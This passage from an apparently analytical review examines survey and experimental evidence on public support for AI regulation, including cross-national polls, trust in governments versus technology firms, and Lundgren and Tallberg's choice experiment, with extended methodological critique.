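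Wording must account for some of this. Pew asked about the country and Ipsos asked about the government, and some Canadians may trust Canada but not its government. Pew's American polls also suggest that wording matters. Distrust was 62% in 2024, when Pew asked about "the U.S. government", 47% in March 2025, when it asked about "the United States", and 67% in 2026, when it asked about the government again. Distrust seems unlikely to have fallen and risen that much within two years.

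The samples also differ. Ipsos surveys people mostly online, and in middle-income countries online samples tend to be younger, more urban and more educated than the population. Pew interviewed Argentines, Brazilians and Mexicans face to face and found much lower trust than Ipsos did in all three countries. But it also interviewed Indians face to face and found much higher trust, so sampling can explain the differences at most partly.

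Ipsos (2025) suggests that low trust in government could explain some of Americans' nervousness about AI, and notes that many of the countries most excited about AI also trust their governments to regulate it. Japan does not fit this pattern. Only 32% of Japanese people trusted their government to regulate AI, almost as few as in the United States, yet Ipsos describes Japan as neither excited nor nervous. The two polls agree so little that a theory about why some countries trust their governments more than others should be tested on both.

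### Democracy scores and acceptance of AI

KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a joint study with the University of Melbourne, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The questionnaire had separate questions on whether AI needs regulation, whether existing laws are adequate, and who should regulate, which other polls combine. It also covered trust in AI systems. People in emerging economies were more favourable to AI than people in rich ones.

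Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, a working paper by two economists, link that pattern to political regimes. They took each country's average answers and compared them with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 10. The outcomes were acceptance of AI, how trustworthy people think AI is, and how willing they are to rely on it. Their equation has the same form as the regressions described earlier, except that each data point is a country:

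average acceptance = a + b × democracy score + controls

Without controls, a country with a democracy score five points higher has average acceptance about 0.67 points lower on a scale of 1 to 7 (b = −0.133). The democracy score alone accounts for almost half of the variation between countries. When Kiss and Rosa-García control for age, sex, education, national income and knowledge of AI, the difference shrinks to 0.23 points (b = −0.046). The relationship remains statistically significant for acceptance and perceived trustworthiness, but not for willingness to rely on AI. Before these controls are added, the democracy score also accounts for 35% to 40% of the gap between emerging and rich economies.

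One possible reason is that people who live with opaque official decisions get used to them, and so mind less when a computer's decision is opaque. Another is that people tend to defend the institutions they live under, and may extend that tolerance to AI.

The relationship held when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, which were outliers, and when they tried two other democracy indices. It also held when they used democracy scores from 2017 to make sure that AI had not already affected the scores.

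The paper claims only a correlation. Its full equation has eleven predictors and only 47 countries, or about four countries per predictor. Using democracy scores from 2017 addresses the possibility that AI changed democracy, but these scores change slowly, and anything that made a country both undemocratic and favorable toward AI in 2024 was probably already there in 2017. Sampling could also explain part of the correlation, since the survey's respondents in Nigeria, for example, were more urban and educated than Nigerians in general. And because the result compares countries rather than individuals, it does not show that people with less attachment to democracy accept AI more; inferring this would be an ecological fallacy.

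A country's acceptance of AI appears to be a poor guide to its demand for regulation. In a YouGov survey discussed below, Spaniards had the most positive feelings about AI of any public polled, and Americans were among the most negative. Yet 73% of Spaniards and 71% of Americans put effective regulation ahead of AI's free development.

### Governments or companies

A survey by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, came closer to asking who should regulate AI. The online survey, run in April 2025, asked 6,961 people aged 18 to 70 in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States how far they agreed with six statements. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports that people in all six countries tended to reject the idea that technology companies should be free to develop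 AI without government restrictions, and wanted the government to decide when AI is safe.

They also tended to agree that only high-risk systems should be regulated and that developers should design AI to be safe and respect users' rights. This is a fairly moderate position, close to the AI Act's approach, and it gives companies plenty of responsibility. As in the October 2022 survey, people could endorse several options at once, so although their answers rule out companies governing themselves with no state involvement, they don't show how people would divide regulation between companies and the state.

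AlgoSoc also asked people to pick three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect. Human rights ranked first in every country. Danes and the Dutch ranked national security above economic well-being, while people in the other four countries did the opposite. This is what one would expect if generous welfare states make people less afraid for their livelihoods, but two countries are weak evidence, and worry about Russia would produce the same ranking.

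Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* concludes that people are more likely to trust governments than business on AI. It compares the 54% who trust their government to regulate AI responsibly with the 48% who trust that companies using AI will keep their data safe. Regulating AI and protecting data are different jobs, so the six-point gap is weak evidence of whom people would rather have as a regulator.

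Pew asked Americans about their confidence in both the government and companies in a single survey, so its results can be used to calculate a range for how many people lack confidence in both, which was not possible with the British and American polls cited earlier. In February 2026, 67% of Americans lacked confidence in the government and 59% lacked confidence in companies. Because these shares add up to 126%, between 26% and 59% of Americans must lack confidence in both. Neither state regulation nor self-regulation would give this group a regulator it has confidence in.

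### Naming a trade-off

In the 2025 Ipsos survey, 79% of respondents said that products and services using AI should have to disclose it, and people in all 30 countries shared this view. Respondents were not told what such a law might cost or what they might lose, which made it easy to agree that AI needs rules.

For research by English, Posthofen and colleagues, the British polling company YouGov asked people in late 2025 to choose between two priorities: governments putting "effective regulations in place, even if this slows down the development of AI", or AI developing freely, even if the industry is less regulated as a result. Majorities chose regulation in every country, from 55% in Romania to 78% in Britain, and fewer than a quarter chose free development in each.

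Ipsos (2026) ran a survey for Google in 21 countries, published in January 2026, with a very different result. It asked whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation or to protect industries that AI may affect through regulation. Worldwide, 58% chose innovation and 41% regulation. The shares choosing regulation can be set side by side for countries in both surveys:

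| Country | Regulation, even if it slows AI down (YouGov) | Protecting industries through regulation, over advancing science and medicine (Ipsos for Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 78% | 46% |
| Australia | 76% | 48% |
| Spain | 73% | 46% |
| United States | 71% | 44% |
| Germany | 59% | 37% |

The gap is 22 to 32 points in each of these countries, larger than most differences between countries within either survey. Both questions name a trade-off, so a drop in support once people hear of a downside cannot fully explain the gap. Support also depends heavily on what people would give up. Slower AI is hardly a sacrifice for the 63% of Americans who told Pew that AI is advancing too quickly, and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. But giving up medical advances looks like a real loss, because nearly half or more of the people YouGov surveyed in each country thought AI had been good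 for healthcare.

The questions also differ in the benefit they attribute to regulation. Google's question presents regulation as a way to protect industries, so someone worried about deepfakes or dangerous models might well choose innovation while favouring strict safety rules. The question is a reasonable measure of the demand for protection from automation discussed earlier, but a poor measure of support for AI regulation in general.

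Mentioning a drawback of regulation need not reduce support for it. In another question, YouGov asked whether governments should enforce rules on large technology companies even at the risk of annoying Trump, or ease off to improve relations with him. Britons favoured enforcement by 75% to 9% and Germans by 64% to 11%. Romanians were the least sure, at 43% to 29%. English and colleagues point out that Trump's unpopularity probably explains much of the support for enforcement, and some respondents may have counted annoying him as a benefit.

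The number of undecided people also depends on the question. About 3% of Americans gave neither answer to Google's question, and about 15% gave neither answer to YouGov's. A third chose "not sure" when the Civic Health and Institutions Project offered it, though its question asked people to predict federal policy, which is harder than stating a preference. Large majorities for regulation probably include many people who have not thought much about it and might change their minds after a campaign about costs.

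### Bans and pauses

None of the cross-national questions above includes a ban or a pause among its answers, so people who want advanced AI stopped have to choose "regulation" and are counted with the majority. Most surveys with questions about bans, such as the American one that Bullock and colleagues analysed, cover a single country.

A survey by the pollster Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries has been cited as evidence that people want "rules, not bans" for AI. A commentary in the online magazine Social Europe reports that 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons think AI is already harming society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Hungary, Italy, France, Poland and Germany, between 41% and 45% were neutral or unsure about AI's merits. The commentator infers that a total ban would be bad politics because people use AI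 and see its benefits. That may be true, but the article cites no answers to a question about a ban.

A better clue comes from YouGov's survey questions about banning political advertising on social media. The Dutch favoured enforcing rules on large technology companies by 68% to 10%, but opposed the advertising ban by two points. Italians favoured enforcement by 38 points and the ban by only two, while Spaniards favoured both by more than 40 points. Strong support for regulating an industry therefore does not guarantee support for banning one of its practices, and the gap between the two varies a lot from country to country.

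Support for a ban on advanced AI in particular ought to depend on how much harm people expect from it. In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. On average, 61% chose nuclear war, 40% climate change, 30% a pandemic, 14% the bees dying out and 13% robots or AI. Because respondents could pick only three causes, the poll understates how many people worry about AI to some degree. It does suggest that in 2025 few people ranked AI among the gravest dangers, which is the belief that would most naturally lead someone to want its development stopped.

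## Surveys that relate trust to support for rules

Few surveys have asked the same people about their trust in institutions and their support for AI rules. Their findings on trust in government conflict, and much of the conflict seems to come from differences in how each study defines trust.

### Trust in governments to control AI

The best evidence that trust in government is associated with support for AI rules comes from the United States. Bullock and colleagues used the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, which 1,099 American adults answered online between May and July 2023. The sample closely matched the census on age, gender, race, education, income and region.

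The study measures support for two kinds of regulation, each as the average of three answers on a scale from 1 to 7. The questions on "soft" regulation covered public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. Those on "strong" regulation covered bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on developing sentient machines. Support averaged 4.79 for slowing and 4.71 for bans, so respondents on average leaned mildly towards both. None of the questions offered self-regulation as an alternative, so the study can show how trust relates to demand for regulation, but not to choice of regulator.

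Trust in government is also an average of three answers. One question described governments as one of the "parts" of AI systems and asked how much people trusted them. The other two were whether governments have the power to regulate AI and whether they have the power to enforce the rules effectively. The questions about companies covered trust in them, whether the creators of language models put safety before profit, and whether creators can control their AI. The survey also measured trust in AI systems, such as chatbots and robots, and perceived danger, from harm to the respondent up to human extinction.

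The coefficients are in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread. If answers follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. A coefficient of 0.23 means that people whose trust is one standard deviation higher have support 0.23 standard deviations higher, other things equal. The regressions also control for age, gender, race, income, education, political orientation and exposure to AI. Each cell in this table gives the figure for slowing development, then the figure for bans.

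| Predictor | Simple correlation | Coefficient, all three kinds of trust in the equation | Coefficient, perceived danger added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in governments | −0.05 / −0.01 | 0.23 / 0.20 | 0.16 / 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 / −0.26 | −0.27 / −0.11 | −0.14 / 0.05 |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.46 / −0.38 | −0.37 / −0.39 | −0.18 / −0.16 |
| Perceived danger | 0.60 / 0.64 | | 0.49 / 0.59 |

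All the coefficients except the one of 0.05 are statistically significant. Trust in governments was associated with more support for both kinds of rule, and trust in companies with less, as Bullock and colleagues had expected.

The positive coefficients in the first row appear only when the regression compares people with equal trust in companies and in AI systems. Without that adjustment, people who trusted governments on AI were no more supportive of slowing or banning it than anyone else. People who trust governments also tend to trust companies (a correlation of 0.50) and AI systems (0.39), and people who trust companies and AI want fewer rules, which cancels out the positive association with trust in governments. Solving for the coefficients using only the published correlations among the three kinds of trust and support for each policy gives 0.23 for slowing AI and 0.19 for bans. This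 reproduces the result without the demographic controls, so they have almost nothing to do with the change of sign.

Both figures are correct. Theories about trust concern what happens when trust in the state changes and everything else stays the same, so testing them requires the coefficient. A politician who wants to know which voters would back a slowdown needs the correlation, which shows that trust in governments does not predict who those voters are.

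The effect of trust is also fairly small. One extra point on the seven-point trust scale goes with about 0.2 points more support for either kind of rule, while one extra point of perceived danger goes with about 0.6 points more support for bans.

This measure of trust is also very close to the outcome, because it is itself about AI. Someone who believes that governments have no power to regulate AI has little reason to ask them to. When Bullock and colleagues kept only the direct question about trust, the coefficient fell from 0.23 to 0.09 for slowing and from 0.20 to 0.09 for bans, so more than half of the apparent effect of trust came from the questions about power. The direct question's simple correlations with support are clearly negative, at −0.28 and −0.20. Its odd wording may partly explain this, since people asked to rate governments as a part of AI systems may be rating the whole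 enterprise. Bullock and colleagues warn that the index may reflect belief in governments' competence to enforce AI rules more than trust in general.

The finding about trust in companies seems more reliable because the correlation and the coefficient have the same sign. For bans, the association disappears after controlling for perceived danger, possibly because people who trust companies see less danger and therefore want fewer bans.

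### General trust in Germany and Spain

Trust looks much less important when the question is not about AI. König and colleagues surveyed Germans aged 18 to 74 through an online panel and kept the 1,025 who passed their checks. They submitted the paper in June 2022, so the answers probably predate ChatGPT. Because few people had thought about the subject, they first explained to respondents what AI assistants are and how they can differ in transparency and energy use. Respondents then rated six kinds of measure for transparency and for energy use.

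The ratings fell into a voluntary group (information campaigns, labels and positive incentives) and a binding group (negative incentives, legal standards and bans). König and colleagues call these "soft" and "hard" regulation. Bullock uses "soft" differently, since a government regulation that slows AI down would count as hard in the German study. Soft regulation in the German study also differs from industry self-regulation, because a government can pay for the incentives and design the labels.

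Germans supported both voluntary measures (averaging 3.8 to 3.9 out of 5) and binding ones (3.5 to 3.6). Trust in government and trust in parliament predicted support for neither. People who thought the parties in parliament competent to regulate AI were more supportive of voluntary measures but not of binding ones, even though they did expect binding rules to work better. The link with support for voluntary measures disappeared when König and colleagues counted only the governing parties. If people were judging whoever would write the rules, the governing parties ought to matter most, so the competence measure may capture a generally good opinion of politicians.

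People who trusted technology companies less also supported voluntary measures less, but trust had no significant link with support for binding measures. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a result about choice of regulator, and it is weaker than the theory predicts. Concern for the living conditions of future generations was the best predictor of support for both kinds of measures.

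König and colleagues include trust in government, trust in parliament and perceived competence in the same regressions. These are closely related, so their effects may be hard to separate, and the competence measure may absorb part of the effect of trust. Still, the German result is not limited to one questionnaire, since *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), with 14,239 respondents in seven countries, also found that general trust does not predict demand for regulation.

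However, it may matter which government people trust. Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues (2026), in *Citizens' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain*, surveyed 1,269 people online in April 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents rated how strongly they favoured regulating AI to prevent social, economic and ethical risks. The average was 6.88, and almost a third chose 10.

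Each extra point of trust in the European Parliament, also on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with 0.095 points more support, or nearly one point across the whole scale. The coefficient for trust in the Spanish Congress was −0.007, effectively zero. Satisfaction with the Spanish government was not significantly related to support either. People who felt that the EU shares their values were more supportive (0.148 per point), but there was no such link for feeling that the Spanish government shares them.

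Miranda Olivares and colleagues also sorted people into opponents (0 to 3), neutrals (4 to 6) and supporters (7 to 10). Each extra point of trust in the European Parliament multiplied the odds of being an opponent rather than a supporter by 0.83, and the odds of being neutral rather than a supporter by 0.93. Over ten points, the multipliers are about 0.16 and 0.48, so trust separates supporters from opponents much better than from neutrals. Opponents are a small group, however, so the results for them rest on fewer answers.

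The researchers conclude that Spaniards rely on Europe more than on Madrid to protect them from AI. That is plausible, since the AI Act is a European law, but the trust results alone are weak evidence for it. The table marks the coefficient for the European Parliament as significant at the 1% level, but its size and standard error imply a p-value of about 0.03. The difference between that coefficient and the one for the Congress could easily be due to chance. The contrast in shared values is larger and more convincing.

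Spaniards who wanted experts rather than the government to make decisions were more supportive of AI regulation. Those who thought politicians competent were, if anything, less so, and were more likely to be neutral. Perhaps they feel that the existing system has the matter in hand. Another possibility is that many supporters would like an expert body to regulate AI, but the survey did not ask who should do it. (Miranda Olivares and colleagues cite the German study as showing that people with little trust in national institutions prefer voluntary rules or none. König and colleagues had predicted that, but their data did not support it.)

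A third survey has no question about trust, but it suggests there may be little for trust to explain. In June 2023, the polling firm Forsa telephoned 1,506 people in Germany for the federal government's press office. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses the answers with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows connect the variables, and the probability of each answer depends only on the variables whose arrows point to it. An algorithm looks for the arrows that best fit the data.

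About 90% of respondents wanted legal requirements for AI. Opinions of the EU's planned AI rules accounted for 33% of the variation in answers, voting intention for 13%, and having recently come across AI in the media for 12%. Income and education each accounted for less than 1%. Among people who thought the EU rules too lax, 93% wanted legal requirements, as did 73% of those who thought them too strict. By voting intention, support was 94% on the left, 88% on the right and 84% in a residual group that included non-voters. If non-voters are less trusting than voters, as seems likely, the 84% figure is weak evidence that distrust lowers demand for legal requirements. But a yes-or-no question can reveal little about such differences when about 90% of people say yes.

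### What trust predicts about climate rules

Research on climate policy has better data on the same problem. In its 2016 round, the European Social Survey asked people in 23 countries to rate, from "strongly against" to "strongly in favour", the three climate policies that CRONOS-3 also covers: fossil-fuel taxes, renewable subsidies and a ban on inefficient appliances. The survey also collected trust ratings, so researchers can see whether the same kind of trust predicts support for a tax, a subsidy and a ban.

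Malcolm Fairbrother, Ingemar Johansson Sevä and Joakim Kulin used this round in a 2019 paper. According to a press release about the paper, *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action* (2019), three quarters of Europeans believed in climate change and its dangers, but only about a third supported higher taxes on fossil fuels. Political trust varied much more between countries than belief did. In countries with little trust, such as Poland and Spain, even people who believed in climate change did not back the taxes.

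*Who do you trust?* (Kulin and Johansson Sevä, 2020) analysed all three policies. It separated trust in parliament, parties and politicians, who make laws and are expected to take sides, from trust in the courts and the police, who enforce laws and are expected to be impartial. The two kinds of trust are correlated (0.63), but many people have more of one than the other.

| Policy | Trust in parliament, parties and politicians | Trust in courts and police | Worry about climate change predicts support better in countries with more trust in… |
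|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil-fuel taxes | Predicts support, and is the stronger of the two | Predicts support | Courts and police, and to a lesser degree politicians |
| Renewable subsidies | No significant link | Predicts support | Courts and police |
| Ban on inefficient appliances | Weak link, slightly the stronger of the two | Weak link | Courts and police |

The first two columns compare individuals, and Kulin and Johansson Sevä control for worry about climate change, left-right position, trust in other people, age, gender and education. Trust in politicians matters most for the policy that costs people most visibly, as the theory of sacrifice implies. An Icelandic study, *When trusting the state is not enough*, similarly found that narrow political trust correlated only with attitudes to fossil-fuel taxes. Trust in a wider range of institutions also correlated with support for subsidies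 and for help to workers who lose their jobs because of environmental policy.

The last column is about country-level trust. In countries where people generally distrusted the courts and police, those who worried about climate change were hardly more supportive of climate policies than those who did not. Where trust was high, each extra point of worry on a five-point scale went with 0.4 to 0.7 points more support, on a scale with a standard deviation of roughly 1. The same held for the ban. This is some evidence that a ban needs a trusted enforcer, and against the idea that distrustful people turn to bans because bans enforce themselves. But the data cover only 23 countries, the pattern was weaker in Eastern Europe, and an individual's own trust did not have this effect.

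The data also give slight support to the opposite theory, that distrust makes people want the state to step in. In one set of estimates, support for the appliance ban was lower in countries where people trust one another more. Kulin and Johansson Sevä also cite an earlier study by Niklas Harring, who found that people in countries with worse government prefer coercive environmental policies to rewards. So trust in institutions and trust in strangers may have opposite effects on support for bans.

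Support for rules appears to depend more on whether people think politicians are competent than on whether they think them honest. *Political trust and public support for climate policy in Europe* (2024) surveyed four European countries and found that people who saw politicians as competent were more supportive of climate policies, while seeing them as honest made no difference. This resembles the American results on AI, in which the questions about governments' power to act predicted support better than the question about trust.

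### How far the climate findings apply to AI

AI rules differ from fuel taxes mainly in who pays. Drivers see a fuel tax every time they buy petrol. Under a law like the AI Act, companies do the paperwork, and customers may never learn that the law made a product slightly more expensive or delayed its release. If trust mainly helps people accept sacrifices, it should have little effect on support for AI rules, as the German and seven-country studies found.

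Of the three climate policies, the appliance ban is the closest to most AI rules. It bars companies from selling certain products, and few buyers will notice what it costs them. Trust only weakly predicted support for the ban. Using the fuel tax results to predict support for AI rules would therefore overstate the effect of trust in government, at least for now.

Trust may matter more when people can see what a policy would cost them. Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2025) asked more than 6,000 people in four European countries about 16 climate policies and varied the implied costs at random. People with little political trust reacted most strongly to the costs. Uppsala University's press release about the study, *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (2025), adds that people with little trust tend to overestimate what the policies would cost them. Similarly, trust in government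 might not predict support for AI rules until the costs become visible, for example when companies withdraw a popular AI assistant from Europe or a campaign blames regulation for the late arrival of a new medicine. People who distrust the government might then be the first to stop supporting the rules.

This is speculative. One could test it by checking whether trust predicts support better among heavy AI users, who already have something to lose, than among other people. None of the AI studies above reports such a test.

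The climate findings also suggest that the AI surveys may measure trust in the wrong institutions. The German and Spanish studies measured trust in governments and parliaments, but not in courts or the agencies that would inspect AI companies. In the climate data, trust in the enforcers predicted support for all three policies and was the main factor in whether worried people wanted action. We don't know whether the same is true of people who worry about AI, but finding out would probably be more useful than asking whether they trust their government.

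### What one-off surveys cannot show

All of these regressions use answers that each person gave in a single survey, so support for regulation could cause trust rather than result from it. This is a particular concern in Spain because the survey took place about a year after the European Parliament approved the AI Act. The arrows in a Bayesian network can't establish the direction either. Cremaschi and colleagues ruled out some directions in advance, such as any arrow from opinions about AI to voting intention, and where the data fit both directions equally well, the algorithm's choice isn't evidence for the one it picked.

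Partisanship can also produce a link between trust and support for rules, and can change its sign. Suppose that the parties are equally large, and that 70% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans want AI slowed down, whether or not they trust the government. In Pew's 2024 survey, about 46% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had some confidence in the government to regulate AI. Most confident people would therefore be Democrats, and 66% of confident people would want a slowdown, compared with 64% of everyone else. By 2026, about 26% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were confident. If views on a slowdown stayed the same, 64% of confident people would now want one, compared with 65% of everyone else, so the sign of the link would reverse.

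The differences in this example are under two points, so partisanship of this kind could not explain all of what Bullock and colleagues found, and they controlled for political orientation. But they surveyed Americans only under a Democratic president. Ideology can also predict policy views better than trust does, as Kulin, Johansson Sevä and Dunlap (2021) found for nationalist ideology and opposition to fossil-fuel taxes in the European Social Survey's climate data. If an AI study measures ideology only on a left-right scale, some of the influence it attributes to trust may come from nationalism.

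A further weakness is that predictor and outcome come from the same questionnaire. Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, or to choose high numbers, which makes unrelated answers look related. In the Spanish study, the strongest predictor was a preference for state intervention, which the researchers measured by asking about rent controls, climate laws and a guaranteed livelihood. These questions used the same introduction and the same scale from 0 to 10 as the question about regulating AI. Some of the link is surely real, but some of it may come from how people fill in a list. (The published standard error is also too small for an average on a scale from 0 to 10, so the researchers probably added the three answers up. If so, the difference in support between the two extremes is 4.8 points instead of 1.6.)

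In the American study, the link between perceived danger and support for rules is the most vulnerable to bias, because the statements about danger and most of those about rules used the same seven-point agreement scale. A habit of agreeing would inflate this link. It would tend to hide the negative link between trust in companies and support for rules, which makes that finding more believable. In a standard check by Bullock and colleagues, a single common factor explained 37% of the variation in the answers, below the customary limit of 50%. They concede that this is weak evidence against bias, and cite an earlier paper by Bullock and Nathan Favero for the view that the only remedy is to take predictor and outcome from independent sources.

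Interviewing the same people repeatedly, as in the Swiss interviews that Devine used to study redistribution, would remove the influence of stable traits such as ideology or a habit of agreeing. None of the AI studies has done this.

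## Experiments in which people choose between regulation models

In a choice experiment, people have to pick one of two complete proposals, so they cannot endorse every option, as they could in many of the polls. The researchers vary the features of the proposals at random to learn which ones influenced people's choices.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment by the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, comes closest to setting state regulation against industry self-regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults online in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

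### How the experiment worked

The proposals differed in three features, each with two versions, which made eight possible proposals. A proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation in AI or people's safety. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and the rules would apply either nationally or internationally. Respondents read in the introduction that rules from technology firms meant private self-regulation.

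Each person made choices about AI at work, in policing and in war, in random order. For each use, they read a short text that gave its benefits and dangers at similar length, then saw three pairs of proposals. For example, a pair might set national safety rules made by the government against international innovation rules made by technology firms. Respondents chose the proposal they preferred, then rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). With nine pairs per person, the experiment produced judgements of 256,302 proposals.

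Because the features vary at random, proposals that put technology firms in charge have, on average, the same mix of purposes and levels as proposals that put the government in charge. If people choose the government proposals more often, the reason must be who makes the rules. Real regulations can't be compared this way because each has a fixed set of features. Someone who approves of the AI Act may care about its safety aims but not about who enforces them.

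### Purpose matters more than regulator

Lundgren and Tallberg summarise the choices in an equation:

chance of being chosen = 0.437 + 0.125 × safety − 0.029 × technology firms + 0.029 × international

Each term is 1 if the proposal has that feature and 0 if not. The 0.437 is therefore the chance that people chose national innovation rules from the government. Aiming at safety raises a proposal's chance of winning by 12.5 percentage points, other things equal. The chance of winning is 0.437 + 0.125 + 0.029, or about 0.59, for the most popular combination and 0.437 − 0.029, or about 0.41, for the least popular. The average chance is 0.5 because one proposal in each pair has to win.

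| Purpose | Who makes the rules | National | International |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Government | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Safety | Technology firms | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Innovation | Government | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Innovation | Technology firms | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Every safety proposal gets more support than every innovation proposal. For example, people prefer safety rules made by technology firms to innovation rules made by the government. They evidently care much more about what the rules are for than about who makes them.

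These effects somewhat understate people's preferences, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs, so purpose could not decide the choice. Dividing 12.5 points by the other 57% gives a gap of about 22 points, which means people chose safety about 61% of the time when one proposal put safety first and the other innovation. The same calculation for the regulator gives 52.5% for the government and 47.5% for technology firms, a real but very weak preference for state regulation.

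Few people seem to feel strongly about the choice of regulator. Average ratings ranged from about 4.5 out of 7 for the least-liked combination, national innovation rules from technology firms, to 4.8 for the best-liked, all above the neutral point of 4. None of the proposals stated a cost, although Gallego and Kuo found that arguments about the costs of regulation lower support more than other arguments do.

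The preference for government also depended on how many choices people had already made. It was 4.0 points stronger for the second use of AI they considered, and 2.9 points stronger for the third, than for the first. Since it averaged only 2.9 points over all three, it must have been about half a point for the first. Perhaps people needed a few rounds to notice that companies would be regulating themselves. A survey with only one set of choices might have found no preference.

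Many respondents were not reading closely. Only 61% passed an attention check, and people chose the first proposal 56% of the time. Neither problem favours any particular feature, because the features were equally common in both positions, but careless answers pull every effect towards zero. Preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed the check.

### Countries and uses of AI

The averages don't show the large differences between countries. The table gives each effect in percentage points, with its standard error in brackets. An effect more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

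| Country | Safety rather than innovation | Technology firms rather than government | International rather than national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | +9.3 (0.9) | +2.6 (0.9) | +4.6 (0.8) |
| China | +1.3 (0.7) | −10.5 (0.7) | −4.0 (0.7) |
| Germany | +21.0 (0.7) | −5.7 (0.8) | +4.2 (0.7) |
| India | +3.0 (1.6) | −1.6 (1.6) | +5.4 (1.4) |
| South Africa | +14.2 (1.8) | +3.0 (1.8) | +7.0 (1.6) |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 (1.2) | −5.2 (1.5) | +3.4 (1.5) |
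| United States | +16.8 (0.7) | −2.8 (0.8) | +0.4 (0.7) |

The standard errors are a better guide than the significance stars in the original tables, because the stars do not match the note beneath the tables. The note defines one star as a p-value below 0.05, but the Chinese preference for safety has a star even though Lundgren and Tallberg give its p-value as 0.072. The stars evidently mark the 10%, 5% and 1% levels.

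Chinese respondents have by far the strongest preference for government over technology firms, although some may hesitate to rank companies above the government even in a confidential survey. Brazilians slightly prefer firms. South Africans seem to as well, but that could be chance. Both preferences appear only in the questions about work. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to alternatives to the state where the state is less able to govern complex technology. That would fit the evidence that views of politicians' competence matter more than views of their honesty, but seven countries are too few to test their explanation.

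People who trust their government to regulate AI do not necessarily prefer government regulation. In Pew's survey, Indians had the most trust in their own country to regulate AI, yet in the choice experiment they were almost indifferent between the government and technology firms. This may be because they also trust companies. Lundgren and Tallberg report that trust in technology companies generally exceeds trust in government, and that the gap is especially wide in India and South Africa.

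The Indian figures are also the least reliable. Only 5% of the Indian sample had little education, so weighting makes some of these respondents count as much as 17 average ones, and 53% of Indian respondents failed the attention check.

People's preference for safety was about the same for all three uses of AI, but their preference for government was 4.6 points for policing, 3.4 for warfare and 0.6 for the workplace, which is indistinguishable from zero (standard error 0.7). The workplace text mentioned AI replacing staff in call centres, warehouses and accounting. If fear for their jobs made people want the state to protect them from employers, the preference for government should have been strongest there. However, "safety against AI harms" is an odd way to describe job protection, so people who wanted that may not have recognised it in any of the proposals.

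### Trust in government predicts who, but not whether

Before the experiment, respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. Afterwards, they rated their confidence in their government and in technology companies. Lundgren and Tallberg could therefore study demand for regulation and choice of regulator in the same people.

They found no clear link between trust in government and demand. People with high trust scored 0.123 points higher than people with low trust (standard error 0.079), after adjusting for country, demographic characteristics, ideology, knowledge of AI, trust in technology firms and how risky people think AI is. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.28, so any effect is probably less than a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Bullock and colleagues found a link in the United States, but they asked about trust in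 governments to control AI.

Trust seems to be related to which regulator people choose. When Lundgren and Tallberg split respondents at the median level of trust in government, the more trusting half preferred government to technology companies more strongly. People who trusted technology companies more had a weaker preference for government, but still slightly preferred it.

The evidence on choice is weaker than the evidence on demand. The splits are exploratory, meaning that the researchers did not commit to these comparisons in advance. They looked at several splits, which makes a chance finding more likely, and they report no test of whether the two halves differ by a statistically significant amount. If they used a single median for the whole sample, the more trusting half probably also contains more Chinese respondents, who prefer government most strongly. Part of the apparent effect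 of trust would then be a difference between China and the other countries. The result for demand does not have this problem, because that regression compares people within countries.

The findings on companies fit the theory less well. People who trust technology firms should see less need for regulation, but those with high trust scored 0.133 points higher on demand for regulation than those with low trust (standard error 0.080). When the regression only distinguishes people who agree that AI requires regulation from everyone else, the link is positive and statistically significant (odds ratio about 1.3). Both regressions hold perceived risk constant, which removes one route by which trust in companies could reduce demand. But the simple correlation between trust in companies and demand, which does not control for perceived risk, is only 0.04, so trust in companies doesn't appear to reduce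 demand in this sample.

People who see AI as a risk agree more strongly that it needs regulation than people who see it as an opportunity, and they prefer safety to innovation by a wider margin. The two groups hardly differ on who should make the rules. Left-right ideology makes little difference to any of the three choices.

### Income, occupation and the elite

High earners agreed more strongly than low earners that AI requires regulation, by 0.62 points (standard error 0.07). This gap is about as large as the gaps between people who see AI as a risk and those who see it as an opportunity (0.63) and between people with high and low education (0.66). When the analysis only counts whether people agree, the odds ratio for high income is about 2.6, which means that if 60% of low earners agreed, 79% of high earners would.

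One would expect the reverse if insecure people looked to AI regulation for protection. Occupation did not predict demand. Managers and professionals scored 0.08 points lower than people outside the labour force, and manual workers 0.09 lower, but both differences are well within the range of chance. Lundgren and Tallberg take this to mean that people in all occupations share the worry about jobs. But their categories are broad. Translators and dentists both count as professionals, though AI probably threatens translators much more.

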